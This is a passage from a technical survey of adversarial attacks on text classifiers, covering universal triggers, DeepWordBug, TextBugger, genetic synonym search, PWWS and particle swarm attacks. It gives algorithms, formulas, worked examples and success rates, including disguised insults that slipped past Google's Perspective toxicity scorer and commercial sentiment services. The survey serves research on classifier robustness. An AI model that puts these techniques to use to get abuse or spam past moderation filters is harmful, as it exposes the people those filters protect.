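Gil and colleagues tested character flips on Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labeled them toxic, then sent the results to Perspective. The average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67 after five flips per comment. Changing "sucks" to "xuxks" in one comment lowered its score from 0.93 to 0.22. Perspective's label changed for 42% of the comments, but this includes changes from "toxic" (above 0.7) to "uncertain" (0.3 to 0.7), so the share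 that passed as harmless must be smaller. In a separate check, the flips hardly affected human judgments, with annotators labeling 89.8% of the original toxic sentences toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active only until December 31, 2026.

### One trigger for every text

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) searches for a short sequence of words that causes the same error when added to any text. An attacker who finds such a trigger can share it with people who have no access to the model.

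The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. It computes the loss for the wrong label that the attacker wants, averages the gradient over the batch, and estimates how much each possible replacement word would change that loss:

estimated change = (new word's embedding − old word's embedding) · average gradient

This is HotFlip's estimate in a different form. An embedding is the product of a one-hot vector and the embedding table, so the derivative at a word's one-hot entry is the dot product of that word's embedding and the gradient at the embedding. The attacker looks for the most negative value, because a lower loss makes the wrong label more likely. For sentiment, the search takes the 20 best candidates for each position, computes their actual loss on the batch and keeps the best one. Checking several candidates greatly improved the triggers,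 but a wider beam hardly helped against classifiers.

Wallace and colleagues attacked an LSTM on SST and barred the search from using sentiment words. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better, with one word cutting accuracy on positive reviews to 46% and ten words cutting it to 13%.

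The ban on sentiment words matters. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, ran the search without it and found the trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%. Sampling words at random and keeping the most damaging ones cut it to 11%, nearly as low. The gradient had a clearer advantage on negative reviews, where it cut accuracy to 9% and random sampling cut it to 20%. A trigger like "sucks lifeless lifeless" also adds a real negative opinion to the review, so the classifier's new answer is not obviously wrong.

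For natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues added one word to the start of each SNLI hypothesis. They searched for the word using the gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). The search excluded a third model, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
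| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Entailment | sad | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

On entailment pairs, the triggers worked about as well against the third model as against the two used in the search. Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data. They ranked the words in SNLI hypotheses by how much more often each occurs with a given label than chance would predict, and "nobody" came first for contradiction. Top-ranked words also worked as triggers. "No" cut DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26% and "tv" to 1.45%, so an attacker with the training data could find good triggers just by counting words.

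Some of these answers may not be errors. If the premise supports "Some men are playing a sport" but doesn't mention their mood, a reader who sees "sad" in front of the hypothesis could reasonably answer "neutral". DA gave that answer for 94% of the entailment pairs with "sad" added. The sentiment triggers are better evidence, because three unrelated words don't change a critic's opinion of a film.

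Triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes" look strange, and a simple filter could catch them. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) noted that the words in this trigger have an average frequency of 14 in SST, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. They used a text generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase, and adjusted the vector by gradient instead of choosing words directly. The vector can take any value, so it can be changed in small steps, unlike words. One resulting trigger, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 27%. An eight-word trigger from Wallace and colleagues' method cut the same accuracy to 15.5%.

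Crowd workers judged 44% of the texts with Song and colleagues' triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unaltered text. Triggers that Song and colleagues built against the LSTM also lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones.

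## Character edits without access to the model: DeepWordBug and TextBugger, 2018

Anyone attacking a commercial classifier has no gradients to work with, only the scores that the service returns. Those can be enough, as Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues showed in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They took nine rude comments from the demonstration website of Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, and altered the insults by hand until the scores fell. The originals scored between 79% and 91%, and every altered version scored 20% or less. Five of the nine show the kinds of edit:

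| Original comment | Score | Edit | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are liberal idiots who are uneducated | 90% | i.diots, un.educated | 15% |
| If they voted for Hilary they are idiots | 90% | id.iots | 12% |
| It's stupid and wrong | 89% | stuipd | 17% |
| Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron | 80% | mo.ron | 13% |
| Screw you trump supporters | 79% | S c r e w | 17% |

An edit that worked in one comment was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of disguised insults. Perspective also gave the harmless comment "It's not stupid and wrong" a toxicity score of 83% despite the negation, which suggests that the score depended mostly on whether certain words were present.

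Nine comments altered by hand show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it works. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, ran a larger test on 24 toxic comments from the same website. They generated 1,000 random disguises of each at two levels of corruption, without searching for the ones that worked best. The originals scored about 0.9 or higher. The average score fell to around 0.5 or below for 18 of the 24 comments with lighter corruption and for 22 with heavier corruption. However, the heavier setting could turn "stupid" into "s7uuupi-d,", which some people would also struggle to read.

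### How DeepWordBug ranks words

DeepWordBug replaces this trial and error with an algorithm. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. The attack ranks the words by how much they affect the classifier's prediction, then misspells them in that order until it reaches a fixed limit on letter changes.

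Gao and colleagues proposed four ways to score a word. Below, F is the victim model's confidence in its original prediction, and the text consists of the words w(1) to w(n).

replace-1 score of w(i) = F(whole text) − F(whole text with w(i) replaced by the unknown token)

temporal head score of w(i) = F(w(1) … w(i)) − F(w(1) … w(i−1))

temporal tail score of w(i) = F(w(i) … w(n)) − F(w(i+1) … w(n))

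combined score of w(i) = head score + λ × tail score

The head score measures how much adding the word to the words before it raises the confidence, and the tail score does the same with the words after it. The attacker chooses the weight λ.

Suppose a classifier gives "not a bad film" a 0.80 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. With invented probabilities for the other fragments, the scores are as follows.

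| Word | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 | 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 | 0.59 |
| a | 0.80 − 0.77 = 0.03 | 0.38 − 0.35 = 0.03 | 0.06 − 0.07 = −0.01 | 0.02 |
| bad | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 | 0.76 − 0.38 = 0.38 | 0.07 − 0.52 = −0.45 | −0.07 |
| film | 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06 | 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04 | 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02 | 0.06 |

Three of the scores rank "not" first. Misspelling it as "nto" replaces it with the unknown token in the model's input, and the probability drops to 0.10. The head score ranks "bad" first, because "not" on its own looks slightly negative and its effect only appears when "bad" follows. Misspelling "bad" leaves the probability at 0.55, so the label does not change.

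The attack then applies one of four edits, shown here on "Computer": swapping two adjacent letters (Comptuer), substituting a random letter (Computnr), deleting a letter (Compter) or inserting one (Comnputer). A swap counts as two units of edit distance, and each of the other edits counts as one. The number of queries grows linearly with text length, because ranking takes one or two queries per word and editing takes none. DeepWordBug does not check whether the label has changed, so it keeps misspelling words until it reaches the edit-distance limit.

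### Why a misspelling works

A random typo seldom produces another word that the model knows, so a word-level model usually receives the unknown token instead. There are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, while a model's vocabulary often holds no more than 50,000 words. This comparison makes such matches look a little rarer than they are, because real words are more similar to each other than random strings are. For example, swapping two letters turns "form" into "from".

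This explains why the kind of typo hardly mattered in Gao and colleagues' tests on word-level models. Swaps did worse than the other edits only because each swap counted as two edits. Changing the vocabulary size between 5,000 and 20,000 words also made little difference.

The unknown token can itself push a classifier towards one label. In the Enron dataset of spam and ordinary emails, about 70% of unknown tokens occurred in spam, so DeepWordBug was better at making ordinary emails look like spam than at making spam look ordinary, which is what a spammer needs. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) reports the opposite bias in a hate-speech detector. This detector correctly labeled 89% of a set of offensive but non-hateful tweets as non-hateful, while the other detectors managed 40% or less. Over 40% of the words in these tweets were missing from its small vocabulary,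 and it associated the unknown token with harmless text. Misspelling the words of a hateful tweet would therefore push such a model towards labeling it non-hateful.

Character-level models have no unknown token for words, but they depend on familiar sequences of letters. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on translation systems. One of their models used filters six characters wide, so a single wrong letter could change the input to each filter at up to six positions. They swapped two letters in each German word of four letters or more and scored the English translations with BLEU, which measures word overlap.

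| Translation model | Clean text | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters over the characters of each word | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 |
| Characters only | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 |
| Sub-words | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 |

They also tried representing each word by the average of its character embeddings, so that the order of the letters doesn't matter. For French, this model scored 34.26 whether or not the letters were scrambled, but only 4.27 when one letter in each word was replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. These texts have an error in almost every word, so the test is much harsher than misspelling a few chosen words.

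### DeepWordBug's results

Gao and colleagues attacked a bidirectional word-level LSTM and the character-level CNN of Zhang and colleagues on eight datasets of news, reviews, encyclopedia topics, questions and spam. They allowed an edit distance of up to 30 and reported the relative loss of accuracy (the drop divided by the original accuracy). The table gives averages over the eight datasets.

| How the attack chose what to edit | Word-LSTM | Char-CNN |
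|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.82% | 10.97% |
| By gradient (white-box) | 16.46% | 22.06% |
| Temporal head | 44.40% | 11.05% |
| Combined | 64.38% | 30.35% |
| Replace-1 | 63.02% | 48.58% |
| Temporal tail | 68.05% | 31.79% |

The choice of which words to edit clearly matters. On AG's News, the tail score cut the LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3%, while random edits cut it only to 89.3%. For the character-level CNN, the attack scores single characters and replaces them with spaces, and the head score did no better than chance. Gao and colleagues had designed the temporal scores for recurrent networks, which process a text in order. Replace-1 does not assume sequential processing and scores each character with the rest of the text in place, which may be why it worked best on the CNN.

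The gradient figure for the LSTM is unreliable. For AG's News, the paper reports that the gradient attack lowers accuracy from 90.5% to 48.5%, which is a relative decrease of 46%, but it lists the decrease as 10.13%. That number may have been copied by mistake from the next row, where it fits. If the 48.5% accuracy is correct, the gradient method's average decrease rises from 16.46% to about 21%, still far below DeepWordBug's 68%.

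With an edit distance of 30, the attack on the LSTM misspells up to 30 words, because each substituted letter falls in a different word. That is 16% of an average Enron email but nearly three quarters of an average AG's News item, which has about 41 words. In one altered email about gas pipelines, "would you have" became "woulg yuo hvae" and "system to the carthage curve" became "ststem tp hte caethage curve". A patient reader can work out the meaning, but anyone would notice the misspellings. This makes the random result surprising, since it implies that a classifier could lose nearly three quarters of a news item's words and still be right 89% of the time.

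Some attacks on the Char-CNN changed much less of the text. In an item about a Saudi trial, replacing two letters with spaces, to give "co ld" and "ref rm", changed the label from World (0.82) to Sci/Tech (0.81).

The LSTM lost more accuracy than the character-level CNN. Gröndahl and colleagues likewise found that typos and spacing changes hurt word-level hate-speech detectors more than those with character features. Pruthi and colleagues found the opposite on film reviews, probably because their attack searched for the most damaging typo. Gröndahl and colleagues applied fixed rules, and DeepWordBug searches for the best place to edit but picks the new letter at random. A random typo does as much damage to a word-level model as a chosen one, but a character-level model can still use the letters around the typo.

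### How TextBugger works

Li and colleagues designed TextBugger to make fewer and better edits. It tries several changes to each word, keeps the most damaging one and stops as soon as the label changes. The black-box version works as follows:

1. Split the text into sentences and query the victim with each one separately.
2. Discard the sentences that get a different label from the whole text, and sort the rest by the victim's confidence.
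3. In the top sentence, delete each word in turn and record how far the confidence falls.
4. Take the word with the largest fall, try five kinds of edit on it, and keep the one that lowers the confidence most.
5. If the new text's similarity to the original has dropped to 0.8 or below, give up. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise move on to the next word, and then to the next sentence.

The similarity is the cosine similarity between the two texts' vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

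TextBugger's sentence filter saves queries on long texts. In a review with ten sentences of 20 words each, deleting every word in turn would take 200 queries. Querying the ten sentences and then deleting each word of the top-ranked one takes 30, and each edited word adds about five more. The filter helps only if a few sentences determine the label. Li and colleagues considered this typical because most sentences in a review describe facts.

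The white-box version skips the first three steps. It computes the derivative of the victim model's confidence with respect to each word and sorts the words by the result. Both versions edit the words in the same way.

| Edit | What it does | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Puts a space inside the word | f oolish |
| Delete | Removes a letter, but not the first or last | folish |
| Swap | Swaps two adjacent letters, but not the first or last | fooilsh |
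| Substitute character | Uses a lookalike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Substitute word | Uses one of the five nearest words in an embedding table | silly |

Li and colleagues inserted spaces only into words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real ones, although their own example breaks this rule. For word substitution they chose GloVe embeddings, after noticing that another set of embeddings placed "better" close to "worst". GloVe doesn't guarantee synonyms either, but this mattered little because word substitution was among the least used edits. Inserting a space was the most common edit against Microsoft's and Amazon's services, while substituting lookalike characters was the most common against IBM's.

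### Results on commercial services in 2018

Li and colleagues attacked ten sentiment services and models with IMDB reviews, and five toxicity detectors with Wikipedia comments. They ran DeepWordBug on the same texts, with 10% of the words changed. The table shows some of the results.

| Victim | Texts | DeepWordBug's success rate | TextBugger's success rate | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
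| Microsoft Azure | IMDB | 56.3% | 100.0% | 5.7% |
| Amazon AWS | IMDB | 68.1% | 100.0% | 1.2% |
| IBM Watson | IMDB | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Facebook fastText | IMDB | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
| Google Cloud | IMDB | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| Google Perspective | Toxic comments | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |

Against Amazon's service, TextBugger changed 1.2% of the words, which is two or three words in an average review. In one example, it replaced a character with a lookalike in both "Unfortunately" and "terrible", and split "weak" into "wea k". Amazon's classification went from 100% negative to 89% positive. TextBugger took about 33 seconds per review to attack Google Cloud, compared with 267 for DeepWordBug.

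Perspective was harder to fool than most of the sentiment services, but TextBugger fooled it with three in five toxic comments, changing about three words in a comment of average length. In Li and colleagues' tests, texts altered to fool one model sometimes fooled others, so an attacker could get around a limit on queries to one model by preparing the texts on another.

These figures describe the services as they stood in 2018. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which said they would fix the problem in their next versions. Perspective's developers later built a model that works on bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and so needs no vocabulary. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) disguised up to half the letters in English comments, for example by writing "@" for "a". The new model did better than the existing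 Perspective model at every level of disguise, though it did worse as more letters were disguised. It already served ten new languages, but the main English service had not yet switched to it. Nobody can now repeat the early tests exactly, because Perspective's operators updated the model without keeping numbered versions, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye Perspective API*.

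### Readers and a later re-test

To find out whether the edits changed what people understood, Li and colleagues showed crowd workers 500 clean texts and 500 altered ones that had fooled the victim models. Three workers labeled each text as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic. They gave the correct label to 95.5% of the clean texts and the original label to 94.9% of the altered ones. Most of the mistakes in both groups were on a few ambiguous texts.

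The workers also marked anything that looked wrong. They found 30% of TextBugger's edits and 38% of the errors already in the texts, so the edits were no more conspicuous than ordinary mistakes. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot and substituted words the hardest. These results are good evidence that the edits preserved the labels, although the task was easy, since a reader who misunderstands two or three words in a 200-word review can still rely on the rest.

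A re-test three years later gave a much less flattering picture. Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021), in *ReinforceBug*, compared TextBugger with their own attack on Enron emails, tweets, Yelp reviews and toxic comments. TextBugger changed between 21% and 47% of the words, depending on the dataset, and succeeded on 34% to 66% of the texts. Li and colleagues had mostly reported changes of 1% to 11%. (Sabir and colleagues' text gives an average of more than 59%, but the figures in their tables average about 30%.)

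The two settings differed in several ways. Sabir and colleagues trained their own victim models, recurrent networks with accuracies of about 90% to 98%, and chose noisy texts. Their tweets averaged only 15 words, so changing one word altered nearly 7% of the text. Noise and length can't be the whole explanation, because TextBugger also changed 22% to 27% of the words in the Yelp reviews, which averaged 139 words and had few spelling errors.

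The similarity threshold probably matters more. Sabir and colleagues set theirs at 0.60 instead of 0.8, and TextBugger's altered texts had average similarities of only 0.59 to 0.67. The average for tweets was below even 0.60, so they may not have applied the threshold to TextBugger at all. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the attack would have abandoned a typical text of this kind long before changing so many words. The re-test therefore shows how much the original figures depend on a setting that the attacker chooses, but not that they were wrong. A stricter threshold would presumably have lowered TextBugger's success rate in the re-test further.

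Sabir and colleagues' own attack, ReinforceBug, learns by trial and error which edits to which words work across a whole collection of texts. It chooses from 14 kinds of edit, including typos, synonyms and writing "8" for "eight", and is rewarded for lowering the victim's confidence with few changes and few language errors. On the texts used for training, it changed 3% to 11% of the words but succeeded on 15% to 39% of those texts, a lower rate than TextBugger's.

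ReinforceBug also leaves web addresses unchanged, whereas TextBugger altered about 98% of those in the tweets. People may still recognise a tweet with an altered address as spam, but a spammer gains nothing from getting it past the filter if the link no longer works.

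## Synonym swaps found by genetic search and its successors, 2018 to 2019

A spell checker can remove many of the edits that DeepWordBug and TextBugger make. Swapping whole words for synonyms avoids misspellings, but it requires a source of real synonyms, which ordinary embeddings don't provide. Methods such as GloVe build embeddings from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in nearly the same contexts. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) list the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive".

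### Counter-fitted embeddings

Counter-fitting adjusts finished embeddings with the help of known synonyms and antonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues took 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs from two databases of word relations. They defined the distance between two words as 1 minus their cosine similarity, then moved the vectors by gradient descent to reduce the sum of three penalties:

antonym penalty = max(0, 1 − distance), for each antonym pair

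synonym penalty = distance, for each synonym pair

preservation penalty = max(0, new distance − old distance), for each pair of words that started close together

Suppose "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine similarity of 0.7, which gives a distance of 0.3 and an antonym penalty of 0.7. The penalty reaches zero only when the distance is 1 and the vectors are at right angles. The preservation penalty keeps other neighbouring words together, so the embeddings retain most of the information learned from ordinary text. The procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

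After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The rank correlation between GloVe's similarities and human similarity ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, while the average human rater reached 0.78. Each word still has only one vector, however many meanings it has. The counter-fitted neighbours of "bad" include "inclement", "naughty" and "rotten", which suit weather, children and fruit respectively but are not interchangeable.

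### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used counter-fitted embeddings in a score-based black-box attack. Even with a few substitutes per word, an attacker can't try every combination. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted a median of 10^31 possible versions of an IMDB review under similar rules. Alzantot and colleagues therefore searched with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones.

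Every alteration comes from a step called Perturb:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings and discard any at a distance above 0.5.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, use a language model to score how well it fits the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
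4. Query the victim with each of the four and keep the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

The language model deals with some of the problems of multiple meanings, since "inclement acting" should score lower than "rotten acting".

The attack begins by applying Perturb to the original text 60 times to create a population of 60. The fitness of each text is the victim's probability for the target label. If the victim assigns that label to the fittest text, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the attack copies the fittest text into the next generation and fills the other 59 places with children. For each child, it draws two parents with probabilities proportional to their fitness, takes each word at random from one parent or the other (crossover), and then applies Perturb to the result (mutation). The attack stops after 20 generations if it has not succeeded.

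One IMDB review began "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the victim labeled it negative with 78% confidence. Here is how two invented parents could produce a child:

| Text | Word before "acting" | Word before "plot" | Word before "choice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | horrific | terrible | terrible |
| Parent B | terrible | terrible | horrifying |
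| Child after crossover | horrific | terrible | horrifying |
| Child after Perturb | horrific | horrific | horrifying |

The parents differ in two places, so a child has a one in four chance of inheriting both changes and the same chance of inheriting neither. Selection favors fitter parents only slightly. If parent A has a fitness of 0.30 and parent B has 0.36, the attack draws B 1.2 times as often as A. The final version in the paper has the three changes in the last row, plus "regarded" for "considered" and "youngsters" for "kids". The victim model labeled it positive with 59.8% confidence.

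The settings imply a rough limit on the number of queries. Each of the 60 texts in a generation needs four queries for Perturb and one for its fitness:

60 × (4 + 1) × 20 = 6,000 queries

An attack that succeeds early needs fewer queries. DeepWordBug's method of ranking words takes 100 to 200 queries for a 100-word review. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) later reported an average of 6,493 queries for the genetic attack on 50 IMDB reviews, with BERT as the victim. BERT's accuracy after the attack was still 45.7%. The query count agrees with the estimate above partly by coincidence. The estimate doesn't depend on text length, but the same test gave 28,508 queries for fake-news articles averaging 885 words, so it must have used other settings or counted queries that the estimate leaves out.

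### What the genetic attack achieved

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM trained on IMDB and a simpler network, trained on SNLI, that adds up the word embeddings of each sentence. As a baseline, they applied Perturb repeatedly to a single text.

| Attack | Dataset | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Perturb | IMDB | 52% | 19% |
| Genetic | IMDB | 97% | 14.7% |
| Genetic | SNLI | 70% | 23% |

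Crossover is probably part of the reason the genetic attack changes fewer words, because a child can get an original word back from one of its parents, while the baseline keeps adding changes. The baseline is also weak because it picks words at random rather than looking for the most important ones. It changed 19% of words on average, close to the 20% limit that Alzantot and colleagues set for IMDB, so it would presumably have succeeded more often with a looser limit.

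The IMDB reviews averaged 229 words, but Alzantot and colleagues cut them to 100, so changing 14.7% of the words meant changing about 15. On SNLI they let the attack change up to 25% of the hypothesis, which is at most two words at the average length of nine. Two words out of nine is 22%, so the successful attacks mostly used their full allowance. The SNLI attack was also targeted, aiming to change "entailment" to "contradiction" or the reverse. In one example, the premise described a runner striving for the finish line, and changing only "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis changed the prediction from entailment (86%) to contradiction (43%).

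Twenty volunteers labeled 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. There is no comparable figure for unaltered reviews, so some of the other 7.7% may be ordinary disagreement. The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The mean rating was 2.23, not far below the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though Alzantot and colleagues called the perceived difference small. Later researchers asked more probing questions about meaning. Adding 1,000 altered reviews to the LSTM's training data did not make it more resistant to the attack.

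Jia and colleagues noted that Perturb looks up the neighbours of whatever word is currently in the text, so the attack can replace the same word several times and drift away from its meaning. To measure how far this drift can go, they linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its permitted neighbours. They found 19,122 words connected to one another, directly or through other words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their version of the attack only uses neighbours of the words in the original sentence and replaces each word at most once. The attack still succeeded without drift. Run for 40 generations instead of 20, it reduced a CNN's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 89% to 7.9%.

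### Greedy search over every word

Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar attack in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*. It also uses counter-fitted neighbours, but with a greedy search. At each step, the attack tries replacing each word with each of its 15 nearest neighbours, then makes the one swap that most raises the probability of the wrong label. It stops when that probability reaches 0.7 or when it has replaced half the words. A 100-word review has up to 1,500 possible swaps at each step, so replacing 15 words could take more than 20,000 queries.

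Two constraints are meant to preserve the text's meaning and grammar. The average of the text's word vectors may move by no more than 0.2, and the natural logarithm of the text's probability under a language model may change by no more than 2, a factor of about 7.4 in the probability. The meaning constraint is weak for long texts, because swapping one word in 100 moves the average by only a hundredth of the distance between the two words' vectors. Kuleshov and colleagues dropped the language-model constraint for spam because spam was often too badly written for the constraint to be useful.

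| Victim | Yelp, clean | Yelp, random swaps | Yelp, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 87.9% | 86.8% | 9.0% |
| LSTM | 95.3% | 94.5% | 24.0% |
| Word-level CNN | 94.9% | 94.7% | 39.0% |
| Character-level CNN | 95.1% | 93.1% | 53.0% |

The LSTM's fall in accuracy corresponds to a success rate of 75%. Random swaps from the same lists had almost no effect, so the choice of synonym matters a great deal.

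Naive Bayes was the most vulnerable of the four, and its weakness is the easiest to explain. It is a linear classifier that gives each word a fixed weight based on how often the word occurs in each class. If "certainly" occurred more often in negative training reviews than "definitely", replacing "definitely" with "certainly" shifts a review's score toward negative. In a large vocabulary, some synonyms will differ in this way by chance, and others because one has additional uses, as "awfully" does in "awfully bad". Kuleshov and colleagues argued that neural networks have the same weakness in their embeddings, and a second one in the layers above, which resemble those of image classifiers.

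Crowd workers correctly labeled 93% of the original Yelp reviews and 87% of the altered ones. For spam, they correctly labeled 87% of the original emails and 93% of the altered ones. With 100 texts per task, differences of this size may be noise. Some swaps clearly changed the meaning of a text. "Shooting" became "filming" in a headline about an attack, and "republicans backing Trump" became "republicans backing Obama". In a restaurant review, "the second worst thai food" became "the second largest thai food" and "chewy" meat became "succulent". Naive Bayes rated that review 99% negative before the attack and 0% negative after it, but the attack had removed some of the reviewer's complaints.

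### Probability weighted word saliency

Greedy search takes much less computation if the attack ranks the words at the start and goes through them once. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach in a method usually called PWWS. PWWS takes substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Names of people, places and organisations have few synonyms, so PWWS replaces a name with the most frequent name of the same type from texts of other classes.

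For each word w(i), PWWS computes two numbers. The first is the word's saliency S(i), which is the same as DeepWordBug's replace-1 score. The second is the fall in P, the victim's probability for the correct label, when the best substitute replaces the word:

ΔP(i) = P(original text) − P(text with w(i) replaced by its best substitute)

The best substitute is the one that lowers P most. The score that sets the order is:

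H(i) = softmax(S)(i) × ΔP(i), where softmax(S)(i) = e^S(i) / (e^S(1) + … + e^S(n))

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. Here are invented numbers for a text of only three words:

| Word | Best substitute | Saliency S | Softmax weight | ΔP | Score H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | brilliant | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| film | flick | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.058 |
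| ending | conclusion | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |

PWWS starts with "film" because the available swap most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Ordering by saliency alone would start with "superb", whose only good substitute is nearly as positive. The softmax flattens the saliencies, so a saliency of 0.40 counts only 1.4 times as much as one of 0.05, and in practice ΔP largely decides the order. The attack then makes the substitutions one by one until the label changes. At about 3.5 synonyms per word, scoring a 100-word text takes around 450 queries.

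| Victim | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Saliency order | PWWS | Words replaced by PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | IMDB | 84.86% | 3.93% | 2.00% | 3.38% |
| Word-level CNN | IMDB | 86.55% | 9.64% | 5.50% | 3.81% |
| Word-level CNN | AG's News | 90.56% | 59.70% | 56.72% | 16.76% |
| LSTM | Yahoo! Answers | 92.00% | 62.50% | 53.00% | 35.10% |

On IMDB, the new order lowers accuracy only slightly further but changes far fewer words. Against the CNN, the saliency order replaced 14.38% of the words. PWWS was far less successful on topic classification than on sentiment classification, with success rates of about 37% against the CNN on AG's News and 98% against the LSTM on IMDB. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes. Topics may also be harder to disguise because many words in a news item point to the same topic.

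Workers labeled 93% of the original IMDB reviews correctly and 88% of the versions that PWWS had altered to fool the LSTM. One of the printed examples shows a problem with replacing names and numbers. PWWS changed the score in a negative review from "1/10" to "7", and this change alone moved the CNN's prediction from 83% negative to 90% positive. A person would probably still label the review negative because the rest of it is hostile, but the attack altered the most explicit statement of the reviewer's opinion.

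### Sememes and particle swarms

WordNet's synonym lists are short, and many words have no synonyms in it. Zang, Qi and colleagues instead looked for substitutes in HowNet in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019). HowNet describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, which are meant to be the smallest units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other.

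On IMDB, HowNet gave an average of 13.92 substitutes per word, compared with 3.55 for WordNet and 3.44 for the genetic attack's neighbours and language model. A sentence with ten replaceable words has about 3.4 million versions at 3.5 substitutes each, and about 540 billion at 13.9. The longer lists are less accurate. WordNet had no synonym for "pie", while HowNet's substitutes included other foods such as "cake", "cheese", "ham" and "popcorn". In a film review the difference rarely affects the sentiment, but in natural language inference, replacing "pie" with "ham" could easily change the correct answer.

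Zang and colleagues searched this larger space with particle swarm optimisation. Each of 60 "particles" is a version of the text, and each starts with one word replaced. The attack records the best version that each particle has reached and the best that any particle has reached, as measured by the target label's probability. For every word position, a particle has a velocity v, which the attack updates as follows:

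new v = ω × v + (1 − ω) × (a + b)

Here a is 1 if the particle's current word matches the word in its own best version and −1 if it doesn't, and b is defined the same way for the best version overall. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. The particle may then move towards its own best version, and after that towards the overall best, copying each word with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). It mostly follows its own best version early in the search and the overall best later. Finally, the attack may swap one more word at random, and this swap becomes less likely as the number of changes grows.

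Oddly, the formula lowers v when a word differs from both best versions, so the particle becomes less likely to copy the better word where copying would make a difference. The probability of copying never reaches zero, so the swarm can still converge, but more slowly.

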